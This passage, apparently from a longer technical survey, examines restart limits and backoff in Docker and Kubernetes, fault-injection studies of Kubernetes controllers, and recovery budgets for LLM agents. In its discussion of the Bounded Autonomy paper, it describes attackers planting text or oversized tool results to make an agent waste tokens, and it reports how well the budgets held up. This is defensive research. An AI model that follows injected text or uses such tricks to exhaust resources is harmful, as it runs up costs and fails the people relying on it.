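Docker, which runs containers on a single machine, can already limit restarts. *docker run, add restart option "limited"* (2024) notes that the setting "on-failure:3" restarts a container up to three times if it exits with an error code. It requests the same limit for containers that exit with a success code, because not all programs report their errors correctly.

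The Kubernetes proposal KEP-3322 would have added a setting called maxRestartTimes, only for pods with the OnFailure policy. Its default of -1 meant unlimited restarts, so existing pods would behave as before. An early draft gave each container its own allowance, but kerthcet's *Check restartCount of all containers* changed this to a single total for the whole pod. When the total exceeded the maximum, the pod would fail with the reason ExceedMaxRestartTimes. With a maximum of ten, the container in the table would stop after a little over half an hour.

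The draft text has two weaknesses. It counts restarts over the pod's whole life, with no window or reset rule, and it does not cover pods that use the Always restart policy. The setting would therefore not have helped Red Hat's customer, whose pods used Always, and it would have left out most long-running services, because Deployments require that policy.

Kubernetes' developers are still considering a restart limit, but they have put other changes first. *KEP-5307*, which lets the kubelet restart a container only after certain exit codes, describes maxRestartTimes as an ongoing proposal and excludes it from its own goals. It sketches a possible later rule that would stop retrying a container after ten restarts. The version it proposes has only one action, "Restart", so a rule can add restarts but can't end them. The developers acknowledge that a container might keep exiting with a restartable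 code because of a fault that never clears, and they rely on the growing delay between restarts to limit the load.

### When a controller repairs the wrong thing

The kubelet's delays respond to containers that fail, so they offer no protection if a controller acts on wrong information while every container works properly. Barletta and colleagues began studying this problem by collecting 81 failures that companies had described online. Fifteen of the 81 were outages of a whole cluster, and 33 came from wrong settings or other human mistakes. Companies tend to publish their most dramatic failures, so these proportions are a poor guide to how common each kind is.

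In one of these failures, the API server became intermittently unavailable and the kubelets couldn't report that their nodes were healthy. Google's automatic scaling program treated the nodes as failed and deleted and recreated large numbers of them, although their applications were running correctly. Kubernetes has a safeguard against a similar mistake. It stops evicting pods if every node appears unhealthy, since the fault may lie in the reporting. Kubernetes control loops rarely stop making repairs because too many seem to be needed.

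The group then tried to cause failures experimentally, starting with ordinary tools that crash components or delay messages. The cluster always recovered. Restarting works well here because the components hold no lasting data. So the group wrote Mutiny, a program that alters data on its way from the API server to the etcd store.

The test cluster ran Kubernetes 1.27.4 on one control node and four worker nodes. In each experiment, the group reset the cluster, started a small web application and had the cluster carry out one of three tasks: deploying new programs, adding copies of existing ones, or moving pods off a failed node. During the task, Mutiny introduced one error by flipping a single bit, setting a field to a wrong value, or dropping a message. A simulated client sent the application 20 requests a second for 30 seconds, and the group compared the results with 100 error-free runs of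 each task.

Across 8,782 injections, the worst effect on the cluster was:

| Outcome | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5,960 | 67.8% |
| Pods restarted or started late | 109 | 1.2% |
| A service had too few pods or other resources | 821 | 9.4% |
| A service had too many | 1,295 | 14.8% |
| A service had network faults | 315 | 3.6% |
| The cluster could no longer respond to changes | 245 | 2.8% |
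| Services across the cluster failed | 37 | 0.4% |

The first row overstates how well Kubernetes recovers. In about 18 percent of experiments, nothing requested the altered object again, so the error could not do harm. Excluding these experiments, the share with no effect falls to about 61 percent.

Lost messages did much less damage than wrong values. Of 505 dropped messages, 460 had no effect and none caused either of the two worst outcomes, because a controller that misses one update can act on the next comparison. Flipped bits caused one of those outcomes in 2.7 percent of cases, and wrong values did so in 4.6 percent. Comparing the cluster with its desired state can't correct an error in the desired state, or in the data that controllers use to recognise their own pods.

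The most striking failure began with a single wrong bit in a label, a short piece of text that links a pod to the DaemonSet it belongs to. The controller could no longer match the existing pods to the DaemonSet, so it created new ones, and because it couldn't match those either, it kept creating more. The new pods used up the cluster's computing capacity. Because DaemonSet pods have high priority, Kubernetes removed the application's pods to make room for them. Eventually the records of these pods could fill the control node's disk and stop etcd. The group found the same pattern in a talk by Airbnb, where wrong labels had led to endless new containers.

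CrashLoopBackOff could not slow this loop because no container had crashed. Every new pod was healthy, and every step the controller took was correct given its data. In another experiment, a corrupted Deployment no longer appeared in the cluster's lists but still caused a controller to create pods that were already shutting down. New pods eventually appeared about as fast as old ones disappeared, so the number of pods looked stable while etcd filled up.

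Extra copies of the control programs made no significant difference when the group repeated 360 of the injections on a cluster with three control nodes, each with its own copy of etcd. All three copies of etcd stored the same wrong value. In more than 85 percent of the experiments, the user who requested the change received no error message, because the API server confirms a request when it accepts it, before any controller carries it out.

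These percentages don't estimate how often real clusters fail. The group altered fields systematically, whereas real errors may concentrate in a few, and the cluster and its workload were small. Errors introduced on the way to the store did more harm than corruption of data already in it, which Kubernetes often overwrote with a correct copy. When the group altered messages before they reached the API server, the server's checks blocked some dangerous errors, including label mismatches that make Kubernetes create pods endlessly. Still, the injected errors reproduced the effects of 54 of the 81 published failures, so the experiments resemble real incidents reasonably well.

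Barletta and colleagues recommend logging every change to the critical fields and restoring the old value if the cluster's health declines. They also recommend limiting any operation that could overload the cluster, including the creation of objects by controllers as well as the restarting of crashed containers. Administrators can already set a quota on the number of pods in a namespace, which limits the damage from a runaway controller but doesn't stop it from trying to create more.

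Since these experiments, Kubernetes' developers have added separate limits for each task in a Job and optional settings that shorten the kubelet's delays. Neither change limits how many pods a controller can create, and a crashing container in an ordinary service still restarts indefinitely.

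## The push for faster restarts in Kubernetes and AI training, 2024 to 2026

The kubelet's growing delay between restarts protects machines from containers that will never work, but it also holds back containers that would work if restarted. Users complained about this in GitHub issue 57291, which gathered more than 250 positive reactions and became one of the five most popular requests in the Kubernetes project. The issue was six years old when Lorenz (2024), in *Code freeze extension request for one PR for KEP-4603 Tune CrashLoopBackOff*, asked for two more days to finish the first code that addressed it.

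### What users asked for

While preparing KEP-4603, Kubernetes' developers counted what the commenters wanted. Twenty-two wanted containers that had finished successfully to restart immediately or after a short constant delay. Another 19 wanted faster restarts soon after a first failure. Six wanted help for containers that had already reached the five-minute cap, such as a way to reset the delay manually.

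The developers chose to speed up the early restart attempts, which they described as the least requested of the three changes. By their own count, it was the second most requested. It would rank last only if the supporters of a related request, number 50375, were added to the six who supported the third-place change.

An early draft gave containers that exited successfully a short constant restart delay. The developers dropped it because a programmer could catch any error, exit with a success code and get faster restarts, while the operator saw no failures. They suggested that programs meant to run repeatedly should use a script that restarts them in a loop inside the container, as many users already did. The script is a small supervisor with no restart limit, and the kubelet doesn't detect its restarts because the container never exits. But each run inherits whatever the last one left in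 the container, and some users wanted a new container each time to keep one customer's session separate from the next. *A Tale of Two KEPs* (Li, 2026) reports that some users ran their own modified versions of the kubelet.

AI training gave Kubernetes developers a newer reason to make restarts faster. A large training job runs in steps across hundreds or thousands of pods, and no pod can begin the next step until all of them have finished the current one. If one container is waiting to restart, the whole job waits, even if the network or hardware problem that stopped the container has already cleared.

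Suppose a job uses 1,000 machines, and the network comes back at a random moment during one container's five-minute delay. On average the job waits another two and a half minutes, which wastes about 42 machine-hours. If the delay were capped at one minute, the average waste would be about eight machine-hours.

### A shorter default and a setting for each machine

The Kubernetes developers first put two changes into one proposal. One shortens the default restart delay for every container in a cluster. The delay would start at 1 second and double up to 60 seconds, instead of starting at 10 and doubling up to 300. The other lets an operator set the maximum delay for each machine, from 1 to 300 seconds.

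In October 2025, Freund asked for time to separate the new default from the per-machine setting so that the setting could move ahead (*PRR freeze exception request for KEP 5593*, 2025). KEP-4603 kept the default, and KEP-5593 took over the setting.

The two changes have since progressed at different speeds. Kubernetes usually releases a feature first as alpha, which administrators have to switch on, then as beta and finally as stable. According to *Feature Gates*, a Kubernetes list for version 1.36, the new default has been in alpha and switched off since version 1.33. The per-machine setting has been in beta and available by default since version 1.35, but it changes nothing until an operator enters a value. An ordinary cluster running version 1.36 therefore still uses the old delays. Version 1.37 followed in August 2026, and Kubernetes has scheduled 1.38 for 16 December.

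If the chosen maximum is below 10 seconds, the kubelet lowers the first delay to match it. The delay then has no room to grow. A maximum of two seconds means a wait of two seconds before every restart, and a maximum of one second makes the kubelet behave much like daemontools. The table compares the settings for a container that crashes as soon as it starts, ignoring the time that the restart itself takes:

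| Delays | Restarts in the first five minutes | Restarts per day once the delay stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 300 seconds (current default) | 4 | 288 |
| 1 to 60 seconds (proposed default) | 9 | 1,440 |
| 10 to 60 seconds (machine maximum of 60) | 6 | 1,440 |
| Always 2 seconds (machine maximum of 2) | 150 | 43,200 |
| Always 1 second (machine maximum of 1) | 300 | 86,400 |

The proposed default adds only five restarts in the first five minutes, most of them in the first 30 seconds, when a transient fault is most likely to clear. Capping the delay at one or two seconds is a much larger change because it removes backoff altogether.

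Both proposals keep the 10-minute reset rule. The old code set the reset time to twice the maximum delay, so without a correction, a one-second maximum would have cut it to two seconds. A lower maximum reduces downtime for containers that crash slowly. A container that always fails after 9 minutes 50 seconds still never has its delay reset, but with a one-minute maximum it is down 9 percent of the time instead of about a third.

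The kubelet won't start if the maximum restart delay is set below one second or above 300 seconds. A typing error in this setting can therefore leave the machine without its supervisor until somebody corrects it.

### Why the machine's operator chooses the delay

In the first version of the proposal, written for Kubernetes 1.31, whoever wrote a pod's spec could select a restart policy called Rapid, with delays starting at a quarter of a second and growing to one minute. This seems more precise than a machine-wide setting, since only the pods that needed fast restarts would get them.

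Other contributors objected that a pod's author often cannot judge the effect of faster restarts. In a shared cluster, a team may be allowed to see and change only its own pods, while the kubelet that restarts them also manages other teams' pods. A faster restart helps the author, but the extra load affects everyone on the machine. An operator can see all of the machine's pods and is responsible for keeping it running.

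Older kubelets, which can work alongside a newer API server, were also a problem. An older kubelet would not recognise Rapid, and two parts of its code would treat it as Always, one as OnFailure and one as Never. A pod whose author had asked for the fastest restarts might not restart at all. Older kubelets ignore the new per-machine setting, however, and keep their usual delays.

Kubernetes' developers expect operators to set aside groups of machines for programs that need quick restarts and run them there, which keeps the extra load away from other teams. But the restart setting applies to every container on a machine, so one with a typo in its configuration restarts as often as one waiting for the network. The same setting also applies to a training program and any less important helper beside it.

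### What the load tests measured

To test the effect of fast restarts on a machine, the developers filled one with 110 pods, the default maximum. Each pod had one container that crashed immediately, and the kubelet restarted it with no delay, which is faster than the final setting allows. Status requests to the API server rose to about 5 a second when the pods first started, then settled at about 2 a second. The API server kept working normally in every test.

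In one passage, KEP-4603 reports that processor use rose tenfold for the "runtime" and doubled for the API server. In another, it reports a doubling for the kubelet, as do KEP-5593 and Li's slides. These figures can all be correct if "runtime" means the container runtime, a separate program that creates and removes containers on the kubelet's orders. That program does much of the heavy work in a restart, so its processor use could rise tenfold while the kubelet's only doubled.

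The proposals give no raw numbers, however, and a doubling is a small increase if the program was nearly idle. One reviewer made this point about the API server in a note that is still in the document. KEP-5593 also reports that queries to the API server rose up to thirtyfold, which may also reflect a low starting rate. If that rise produced the peak of 5 queries a second, the machine had previously sent about one every six seconds.

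KEP-5593 also estimates the worst case for a one-second delay. Each restart triggers about five status updates, so 110 containers that each restart once a second would send 550 requests a second. The proposal puts the increase over the current default at 170,500 requests every five minutes, but wrongly converts this to about 568 requests per 10 seconds. The correct figure is about 568 per second, which is close to the proposal's other estimate of 5,500 requests per 10 seconds.

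The total of 170,500 is slightly too high. It is based on 310 extra restarts per container in five minutes, but a container that waits a second before each restart can restart at most 300 times. One of those restarts would happen anyway, which leaves 299 extra restarts per container and a total of 164,450 extra requests, or about 548 a second.

With the restart delay set to zero, other limits kept the measured peak to only about a hundredth of that. The kubelet limits its requests to the API server, to about 5 a second in these tests, and this alone accounts for the peak. It also checks on containers in loops that take 1 to 10 seconds, so it can't detect every crash at once. Timeouts, the API server's limits on incoming requests and delays elsewhere in the system slowed things further.

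The request rate doesn't show how often the containers restarted. If each restart produced five updates and each update took its own request, 2 requests a second would allow only 0.4 restarts a second across the machine. That is one per container every four and a half minutes, hardly faster than under the existing five-minute cap. But the kubelet may have merged several updates into one request, which would mean more frequent restarts. Without a count of restarts, the tests can't show how much recovery time a one-second setting would save on a machine in this state.

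The limits that protected the API server could also cause problems for healthy pods on the same machine, because they share a kubelet with the crashing ones. If crashing containers use up the kubelet's allowance of requests, updates about other pods may arrive late. The developers advise operators to monitor how long all pods take to start, including those that have never crashed, and to return to a longer restart delay if startup slows.

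These tests are reasonable evidence that one badly overloaded machine won't bring down a cluster, but weaker evidence about a fault that affects every machine at once. If 1,000 machines each sent 2 requests a second, the API server would receive 2,000 a second. The developers hadn't tested pods with many containers or large downloads at the fastest restart rates, and they did not settle how the kubelet's request limit changes with the size of the machine. They require more tests under extreme conditions before the setting becomes stable.

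### Restarting only after certain exit codes

A shorter delay helps only if the kubelet should restart the container at all. When the hardware is broken, a training job often needs the Job controller to create a new pod on another machine, because a container restarted on the same machine will fail too. But replacing a pod takes much longer than restarting a container, so it is wasteful for a brief software error.

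The pod's restart policy could not make this distinction. Under OnFailure, the kubelet restarts the container after any error code, and the Job's podFailurePolicy works only when the restart policy is Never.

KEP-5307 lets each container in a pod have its own restart policy, with rules based on its exit code. Kubernetes (2025) introduced these rules as an alpha feature in version 1.34, and they moved to beta in 1.35. In one example, the container's policy is Never, but a rule makes the kubelet restart it after exit code 42. The training program exits with 42 when it hits an error that a retry might fix. After any other failure, the kubelet leaves the container down and the pod fails. The Job controller then handles the failed pod.

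Used this way, the rules pass a failure upwards if its exit code is unlisted. This is a more cautious way to treat an unforeseen failure than systemd's RestartPreventExitStatus=, under which a service that exits with an unlisted code may keep restarting.

A restart under these rules doesn't end the pod, and Kubernetes' developers note that the Job controller evaluates its podFailurePolicy only after a pod has ended. So a container that keeps exiting with code 42 can restart repeatedly on its machine without the Job controller treating any of the crashes as a pod failure. On a machine with a one-second maximum delay between restarts, it could restart tens of thousands of times a day. The Job's total time limit, if set, would still end the loop.

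### Restarting every container in a pod

Restarting one container isn't always enough. Many pods have an init container, which does setup work such as writing a configuration file and exits before the main program starts. If the main program damages that file, the restarted program reads the damaged version. Other pods have a sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the main one and may manage its connection to remote storage. If the sidecar crashes and restarts, the main program may keep using a connection that no longer exists.

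Previously, the only remedy was to delete the pod and have a controller create another. Kubernetes' *KEP-5532* (2025) proposes an additional action for the exit-code rules, RestartAllContainers, which works in two phases:

1. The kubelet marks the pod as restarting, kills all its running containers in no particular order and removes them.
2. It then starts the pod from the beginning. The init containers run again in sequence, followed by the sidecars and the main containers.

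The pod stays on its machine and keeps its network address, attached devices and stored files. For training jobs, the proposal describes a sidecar that watches the training program. When the sidecar detects an error worth retrying, it exits with a code such as 88, and the kubelet restarts everything in the pod. The training program then continues from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress.

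This is close to one_for_all, under which an Erlang supervisor restarts all its children together. But the supervisor applies one strategy to all of them, whereas a pod's author can decide that one exit code restarts a single container and another restarts them all. Erlang also stops children in the reverse of their starting order, so a program can stop before the things it depends on. The kubelet's first phase doesn't protect a program in this way. The most important difference is that an Erlang supervisor that exceeds its restart limit shuts down and passes the failure up, while the kubelet keeps restarting the containers with its usual growing delay.

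To keep this restart fast, the kubelet skips the grace period that Kubernetes normally gives containers to clean up when it stops a pod, along with any final command set to run inside them. Every container must therefore survive an abrupt stop, as Candea required of crash-only software. Each one must also be safe to run again, because the kubelet restarts even containers that had already finished successfully and those with the restart policy Never. A container that had sent out a batch of invoices, for example, would send them again unless its author had guarded against this.

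Keeping the pod's files saves time but can preserve the fault, as Spirit's flash memory did. An init container can repair a damaged file only if its author wrote code for that kind of damage. Any other fault in the stored files remains after the restart.

The Google Open Source Blog post *In-place pod restarts* (2026) reports that the action moved from alpha in version 1.35 to beta in 1.36. The developers planned to make it stable in 1.37.

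### Restart loops and their cost in training clusters

In large training jobs, one failure can require restarting every pod, because all of them must resume from the same checkpoint. If a machine crashes in a job that runs one pod on each of 1,000 machines, the usual method is to delete and recreate all 1,000 pods, although 999 of the machines are healthy. In a post about version 1.35, Kubernetes (2026) estimates that this can waste more than $100,000 of computing a month on a cluster of that size. In the developers' benchmarks, recreating only the pods on faulty machines and restarting the others in place with RestartAllContainers cut recovery time from minutes to a few seconds.

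The estimate is plausible, although the post doesn't give the failure rate, recovery time or machine price behind it. If a machine costs $20 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 machines for five hours. A job that lost five minutes at each recovery would lose five hours over 60 recoveries a month, or two a day. That would be only about 0.7 percent of the cluster's time.

Faster restarts also don't recover the work done since the last checkpoint. If a job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average. Cutting the restart from five minutes to five seconds reduces the total loss from 20 minutes to about 15. After that, saving checkpoints more often might help more than restarting even faster.

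A deterministic fault costs far more. If a checkpoint is damaged, or the training program crashes on a particular piece of data soon after loading it, every restart returns all 1,000 machines to the same point and they fail again. At $20 an hour for each machine, the loop costs $20,000 an hour whether the pods restart every five minutes or every few seconds, because the job occupies the machines the whole time. Backoff protects the kubelet and the API server, but it doesn't reduce this cost. To limit the cost, the job needs a rule that stops it after several restarts from the same checkpoint.

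Kubernetes now offers four levels of restart for such a job:

| What restarts | Typical trigger | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| One container | Its exit code matches a Restart rule | The pod and its other containers |
| All containers in a pod | An exit code matches a RestartAllContainers rule | The pod's machine, address, devices and files |
| A pod, on another machine | The pod fails, for example because of broken hardware | The job's other pods |
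| Every pod in the job | A failure that requires a complete reset | Checkpoints stored outside the pods |

This resembles Candea's restart tree, with quicker and narrower restarts at the top of the table. But Candea's recovery manager moved to a wider restart when a narrower one failed. The kubelet's rules depend only on the latest exit code, so a container that returns 42 for the hundredth time gets the same treatment as on the first. Escalation happens only if a program inside the pod changes the exit code. The main training program, whose policy is Never, could do this by counting restarts in a file, since the pod's files survive, and exiting with an unlisted code after the third restart. The pod would then fail, and the Job controller would take over. The watching sidecar couldn't do this by itself because its policy is Always, so the kubelet would restart only the sidecar after an unlisted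 code. Each team would have to write and test its own restart counter.

Restarting a whole job can also disturb other jobs. Thousands of new pods reach the scheduler, which assigns pods to machines, at about the same time, and other jobs' new pods also depend on that scheduler. The Google Open Source Blog compares this to a thundering herd, in which many programs request the same resource at once. In-place restarts avoid the problem because the pods already have machines.

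When a job's pods have to move, it may need to take machines from other jobs. Kubernetes can remove lower-priority pods to make room for higher-priority ones, but it traditionally decides this one pod at a time, so it may interrupt several smaller jobs and still not free enough machines for a large one to start. Two large jobs can also block each other if each gets only some of the machines it needs.

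In its announcement of version 1.37, Kubernetes (2026) describes two beta features for scheduling groups of pods. The scheduler can now wait to start a group until there is room for all its pods, and it can consider the whole group when deciding which pods to remove. These features should reduce pointless interruptions, but neither limits how many times a failing job can request machines again.

Version 1.37 also extends a protection against unnecessary repairs. Controllers work from a local copy of the cluster's data, which can lag by seconds or minutes when the cluster is busy. A controller that reads an old copy may treat a healthy machine as if it had stopped reporting. In a training cluster, one such mistake can send every pod in a job back to its last checkpoint. With the new protection, the controller that monitors machines reads the current record before it acts on an apparent failure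 to report.

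## Restart limits and recovery budgets for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

When a training job crashes, its process ends and leaves an exit code for Kubernetes to read, but an AI agent can fail while its process keeps running. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program that relies on a language model to select and carry out actions toward a goal. The model reads the task and requests an action through a tool, such as searching documents or changing a customer's order. It then reads the result and chooses the next action. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or something stops it. The orchestrator is the program that runs the loop and handles its errors.

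### Why an agent is harder to restart than a process

A process supervisor waits for a process to exit, but a faulty agent may keep running and return a plausible answer. Ge and colleagues recount a case at Anthropic in which users complained that the company's research agent missed information that was easy to find. Until the developers recorded each step, they couldn't tell whether the agent had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or used a tool that failed. A restart limit wouldn't have caught the problem, because it counts restarts and the agent was returning answers normally.

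Each retry also costs money. Companies that provide language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If a conversation is 20,000 tokens long and each failed attempt adds 2,000, ten failed attempts use 290,000 tokens of input.

An agent may also have changed something in the outside world before it failed. If it has already sent an email or refunded a customer, restarting the task may repeat that action.

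Finally, retries are less predictable for agents. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a retry sometimes succeeds where an ordinary program would keep failing. But if the failed attempt stays in the conversation, it becomes part of the model's input, and the model may repeat the mistake. The attempts are then not independent, and the formula pⁿ underestimates the probability of a long run of failures.

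### How nested retries multiply

Agents usually run on several layers of software, and each layer may retry failures by itself. Suppose a network library tries every request up to three times. The tool that uses the library calls it up to three times, the agent uses the tool up to three times, and a job runner starts the agent up to three times. If the service behind the tool is permanently broken, it receives this many requests before the job fails:

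3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

Because the layers' limits multiply, the job takes 27 minutes to fail if each request takes 20 seconds to time out, even though no layer has exceeded its own limit. Restart limits multiply in the same way across an Erlang supervision tree.

If all layers share one budget of ten attempts, the job fails after the tenth request, in 3 minutes 20 seconds. The other 71 attempts would rarely help, because few transient faults would persist through ten independent attempts.

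A shared counter limits the total number of attempts but doesn't control how the layers divide them. In this example, the library and the tool use nine of the ten attempts the first time the agent uses the tool. The agent uses the last one for another request, so the job runner can't try a fresh start, even if nothing else would have worked.

In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 used a simple loop, in which the model chooses whether to retry, skip a step or make a new plan. These projects commonly set no formal limit on recovery. Some agents repeated a failing approach endlessly, while others abandoned a workable plan after a transient fault. Wei also found endless recovery loops in three of four projects that organised their work as a flexible graph, but in none of seven built around a fixed set of states. Wei alone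 made these counts from code and bug reports, and notes that other reviewers might reach different conclusions.

### Trying milder repairs first

Wei proposes Graph Harness, a design that handles failures in a fixed order. Before the agent starts, a planner divides the task into steps and records which steps depend on others. If a step fails, the system first retries it. When the retries run out, the system tries to patch only the part that failed. The planner may produce a new plan only if the patch also fails. The language model can diagnose the failure, but it can't skip ahead to a stronger repair.

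This order prevents an agent from repeatedly making new plans without completing any. It resembles Candea's restart tree, and similar arithmetic applies. If a retry costs 10 cents and a new plan costs a dollar, retrying first saves money on average if it works more than one time in ten.

The rule works poorly when the plan is wrong. Wei gives the example of a plan that requires two alternative fixes to a program to both succeed, when only one can. The system retries the hopeless fix, then patches it, and only then makes a new plan. However, a fixed order still works when the system misjudges the cause of a failure.

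Graph Harness has no working implementation and no experimental results. Wei claims to prove that execution always ends under certain assumptions, and proposes an experiment with seven groups.

### Choosing a repair to fit the failure

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, choose the repair according to the kind of failure. Their orchestrator watches for signs of trouble, infers the likely cause and looks up the actions for it:

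- **A tool times out:** retry after a delay, or use an equivalent tool.
- **A tool rejects the agent's request as invalid:** correct the request.
- **A document is out of date:** fetch a newer one.
- **Two sources disagree:** check an independent source.
- **The agent repeats itself without progress:** end the loop, then return to an earlier checkpoint or hand the task over.

The orchestrator keeps six counters, for retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to another model, time and cost. Every recovery action reduces the relevant counters, even if it fails, and nothing refills them. With three retries, two new plans and one substitute tool, a task gets at most six recovery actions. If each new plan restored the retries, the same settings would allow 12. When the budget runs out, the orchestrator returns a partial answer with a warning if that is safe, and otherwise hands the task over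 or stops.

The main experiment used simulated agents without a live language model. Babu and Agrawal wrote 100 tasks, including document searches, calculations and the comparison of conflicting evidence, and made the tools fail at random at rates from 0 to 50 percent per step. The faults were of seven kinds. Across 9,000 runs, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Success overall | Success at fault rates of 40 and 50 percent | Average calls per task |
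|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| Simple agent loop | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| Targeted recovery | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

The last column counts every call to a tool, planner or verifier as one unit, so it is only a rough guide to cost.

Targeted recovery might have done better simply because it made more attempts. To test this, Babu and Agrawal gave three of the methods equal numbers of recovery attempts, at fault rates of 20 and 40 percent. Each figure in the next table covers 600 runs:

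| Method | 1 attempt allowed | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Targeted recovery | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Targeted recovery did about as well with one attempt as plain retrying did with two, so diagnosing the failure saved about one attempt. The advantage almost disappeared with a budget of five attempts, where retrying failed in about 5 of 600 runs and targeted recovery failed in none.

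With the same limit of one attempt, targeted recovery averaged 3.13 calls per task, retrying 2.15 and replanning 3.45. Much of the difference between targeted recovery and retrying came from the verifier, which checked the result of every run. In a separate test of 9,000 runs, removing the verifier left success unchanged at 99.3 percent and cut the average from 3.30 calls to 2.30, close to the average for retrying. Removing the diagnosis instead of the verifier lowered success to 95.7 percent.

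Diagnosing the fault helped most when a plain retry was the wrong response. In runs with at least one fault, targeted recovery beat retrying by 27 to 31 percentage points for partial responses, malformed output, changed data formats and outdated documents. The gain was 11 to 16 points for unavailable tools, contradictory evidence and timeouts.

The simulation probably makes retrying look more effective than it is, because it draws a new random fault for each attempt. An outdated document often becomes current when the agent requests it again, whereas a real one would usually still be outdated. Because so few of its faults are deterministic, the experiment can't show how much an agent wastes on retries that will never work, or when it should stop.

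Other features of the experiment favour targeted recovery. Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the list of repairs, and they acknowledge that the repairs may fit the faults unusually well. They also describe the faults as matched across methods, but the random seed depends on the method, so each method faced different faults. That probably matters little over hundreds of runs, and a gap of six to nine points with one attempt is unlikely to be luck.

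Babu and Agrawal's results with a live language model, which they don't name, are much weaker. Retrying, replanning and targeted recovery each completed all 30 of their runs, on 15 tasks. Replanning and targeted recovery both had a recovery score of 46.7 percent, compared with 20 percent for retrying. In 180 further runs with different budgets, all three methods again completed every task. There is therefore no evidence yet that targeted recovery completes more tasks with a live model.

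### Failures that produce no error

A recovery rule can act only when something reports a failure. In another 7,200 simulated runs, Babu and Agrawal made tools return wrong answers that looked normal. Without a verifier, every method accepted some of them, and between 13 and 18 percent of the completed answers were wrong. Targeted recovery did no better than retrying, because neither detected the errors. With a verifier, targeted recovery completed every task, using an average of 3.12 calls instead of 1.74.

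But this verifier checked answers against each task's known success criteria, so it effectively had an answer key. A real agent would need a second model or a check of outside records, and either can be wrong. In the live-model test, turning on the verifier raised successful runs from 29 to 30 out of 30.

The same difficulty affects the reset rule. The kubelet resets its crash backoff once a container has run for ten minutes, but an agent can run for hours without making progress. A more useful rule would reset the backoff only after the agent completes work that another program can confirm.

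### A budget that restarts cannot refill

A recovery budget covers only what the orchestrator recognises as recovery, so an agent that loops without an error can spend heavily before those counters increase. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the total tokens an agent uses. Its design defends against attackers who plant text in documents or tool results to make an agent waste money, but the limit applies equally to accidental waste.

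A trusted program, the Host, keeps the token accounts where the agent can't change them. It divides a task into subtasks and gives each one a single token allowance. It grants no more tokens for a retry, a restart, a new plan, a renamed subtask or a new agent identity. Before releasing the allowance for the next subtask, the Host confirms that the earlier work is complete by checking outside records, such as the customer's order, rather than relying on the agent's claim.

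Before each call to the model, the Host reserves enough tokens for the request and the longest permitted answer. Suppose a subtask has 20,000 tokens left, the request takes 8,000 and the answer may take up to 16,000. The call could use 24,000 tokens, so the Host refuses it, even if the answer would probably take only 500. After a permitted call, the Host returns the unused tokens to the budget. Token use therefore can't exceed the cap, provided every call goes through the Host and the model's provider enforces the maximum answer length.

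Recovery draws on a separate pool, which in the experiments held 10 percent of the total tokens and allowed three attempts. A cap of one million tokens would leave 900,000 for ordinary work and 100,000 for recovery. All interrupted subtasks share the pool, and a failed attempt uses up one of the three. Nothing refills the pool, because an attacker could otherwise cause interruptions to obtain more tokens. This design avoids a weakness of older supervisors such as Erlang's, systemd and the kubelet, which can all lose their counts in a restart.

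However, it closes the gap only within one run of a task. If a job runner restarts the failed task as a new run, the Host sets up a new cap and a new recovery pool, so whatever starts the runs needs a limit too.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on τ²-bench, a benchmark of mostly customer service tasks, including airline bookings, shop orders, telephone accounts and banking questions. They ran 127 test tasks with each of two models, comparing the design with an agent that divided tasks into subtasks the same way but had no budgets. Without attacks, the budgets did little harm overall. With the Qwen3.8-Flash model, both agents completed 76 percent of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with budgets completed 86 percent, against 83 percent without, and used 1.4 percent fewer tokens.

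The next table shows the strongest version of each attack on the Qwen agent:

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Effect of budgets on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

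The budgets worked best against the oversized result, where they also saved about 74 percent of the tokens with DeepSeek. Against the repeated text, they saved tokens because the agent finished fewer tasks. Its completion rate fell from 57 percent without budgets to 43 percent with them, and the tokens used for each success rose from about 482,000 to about 495,000.

The false timeouts most resemble a crash loop, but four errors per task are a mild test. They raised consumption by only about 22 percent for the agent without budgets, so there was little waste to prevent. A tool that failed permanently would show more clearly how much the limit helps.

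The group also kept the budgets but switched off recovery. These results average all the strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Share of recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized result | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| False timeouts | 55% | 31% | 32% |

The budgets alone stopped many tasks that the agents could still have completed. A small recovery pool saved a large share of these tasks, and the agents used less than 40 percent of it. This is the best evidence so far that a tight limit on agents works better with a bounded recovery pool than alone.

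It is less clear how to choose the allowances. The Host bases them on token use in ordinary training runs, plus a margin taken from near the top of the range. The formula assigns an infinite score to any task the agent failed. For the 23 airline training tasks, it selects the highest score, so one failure would leave no usable allowance. One practice domain had only three training tasks, too few by the paper's own rule. Chen and colleagues report results for both domains without explaining how they dealt with these problems. The method also needs a history of successful runs, which a company won't have for a new kind of task.

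### Starting again with a clean context

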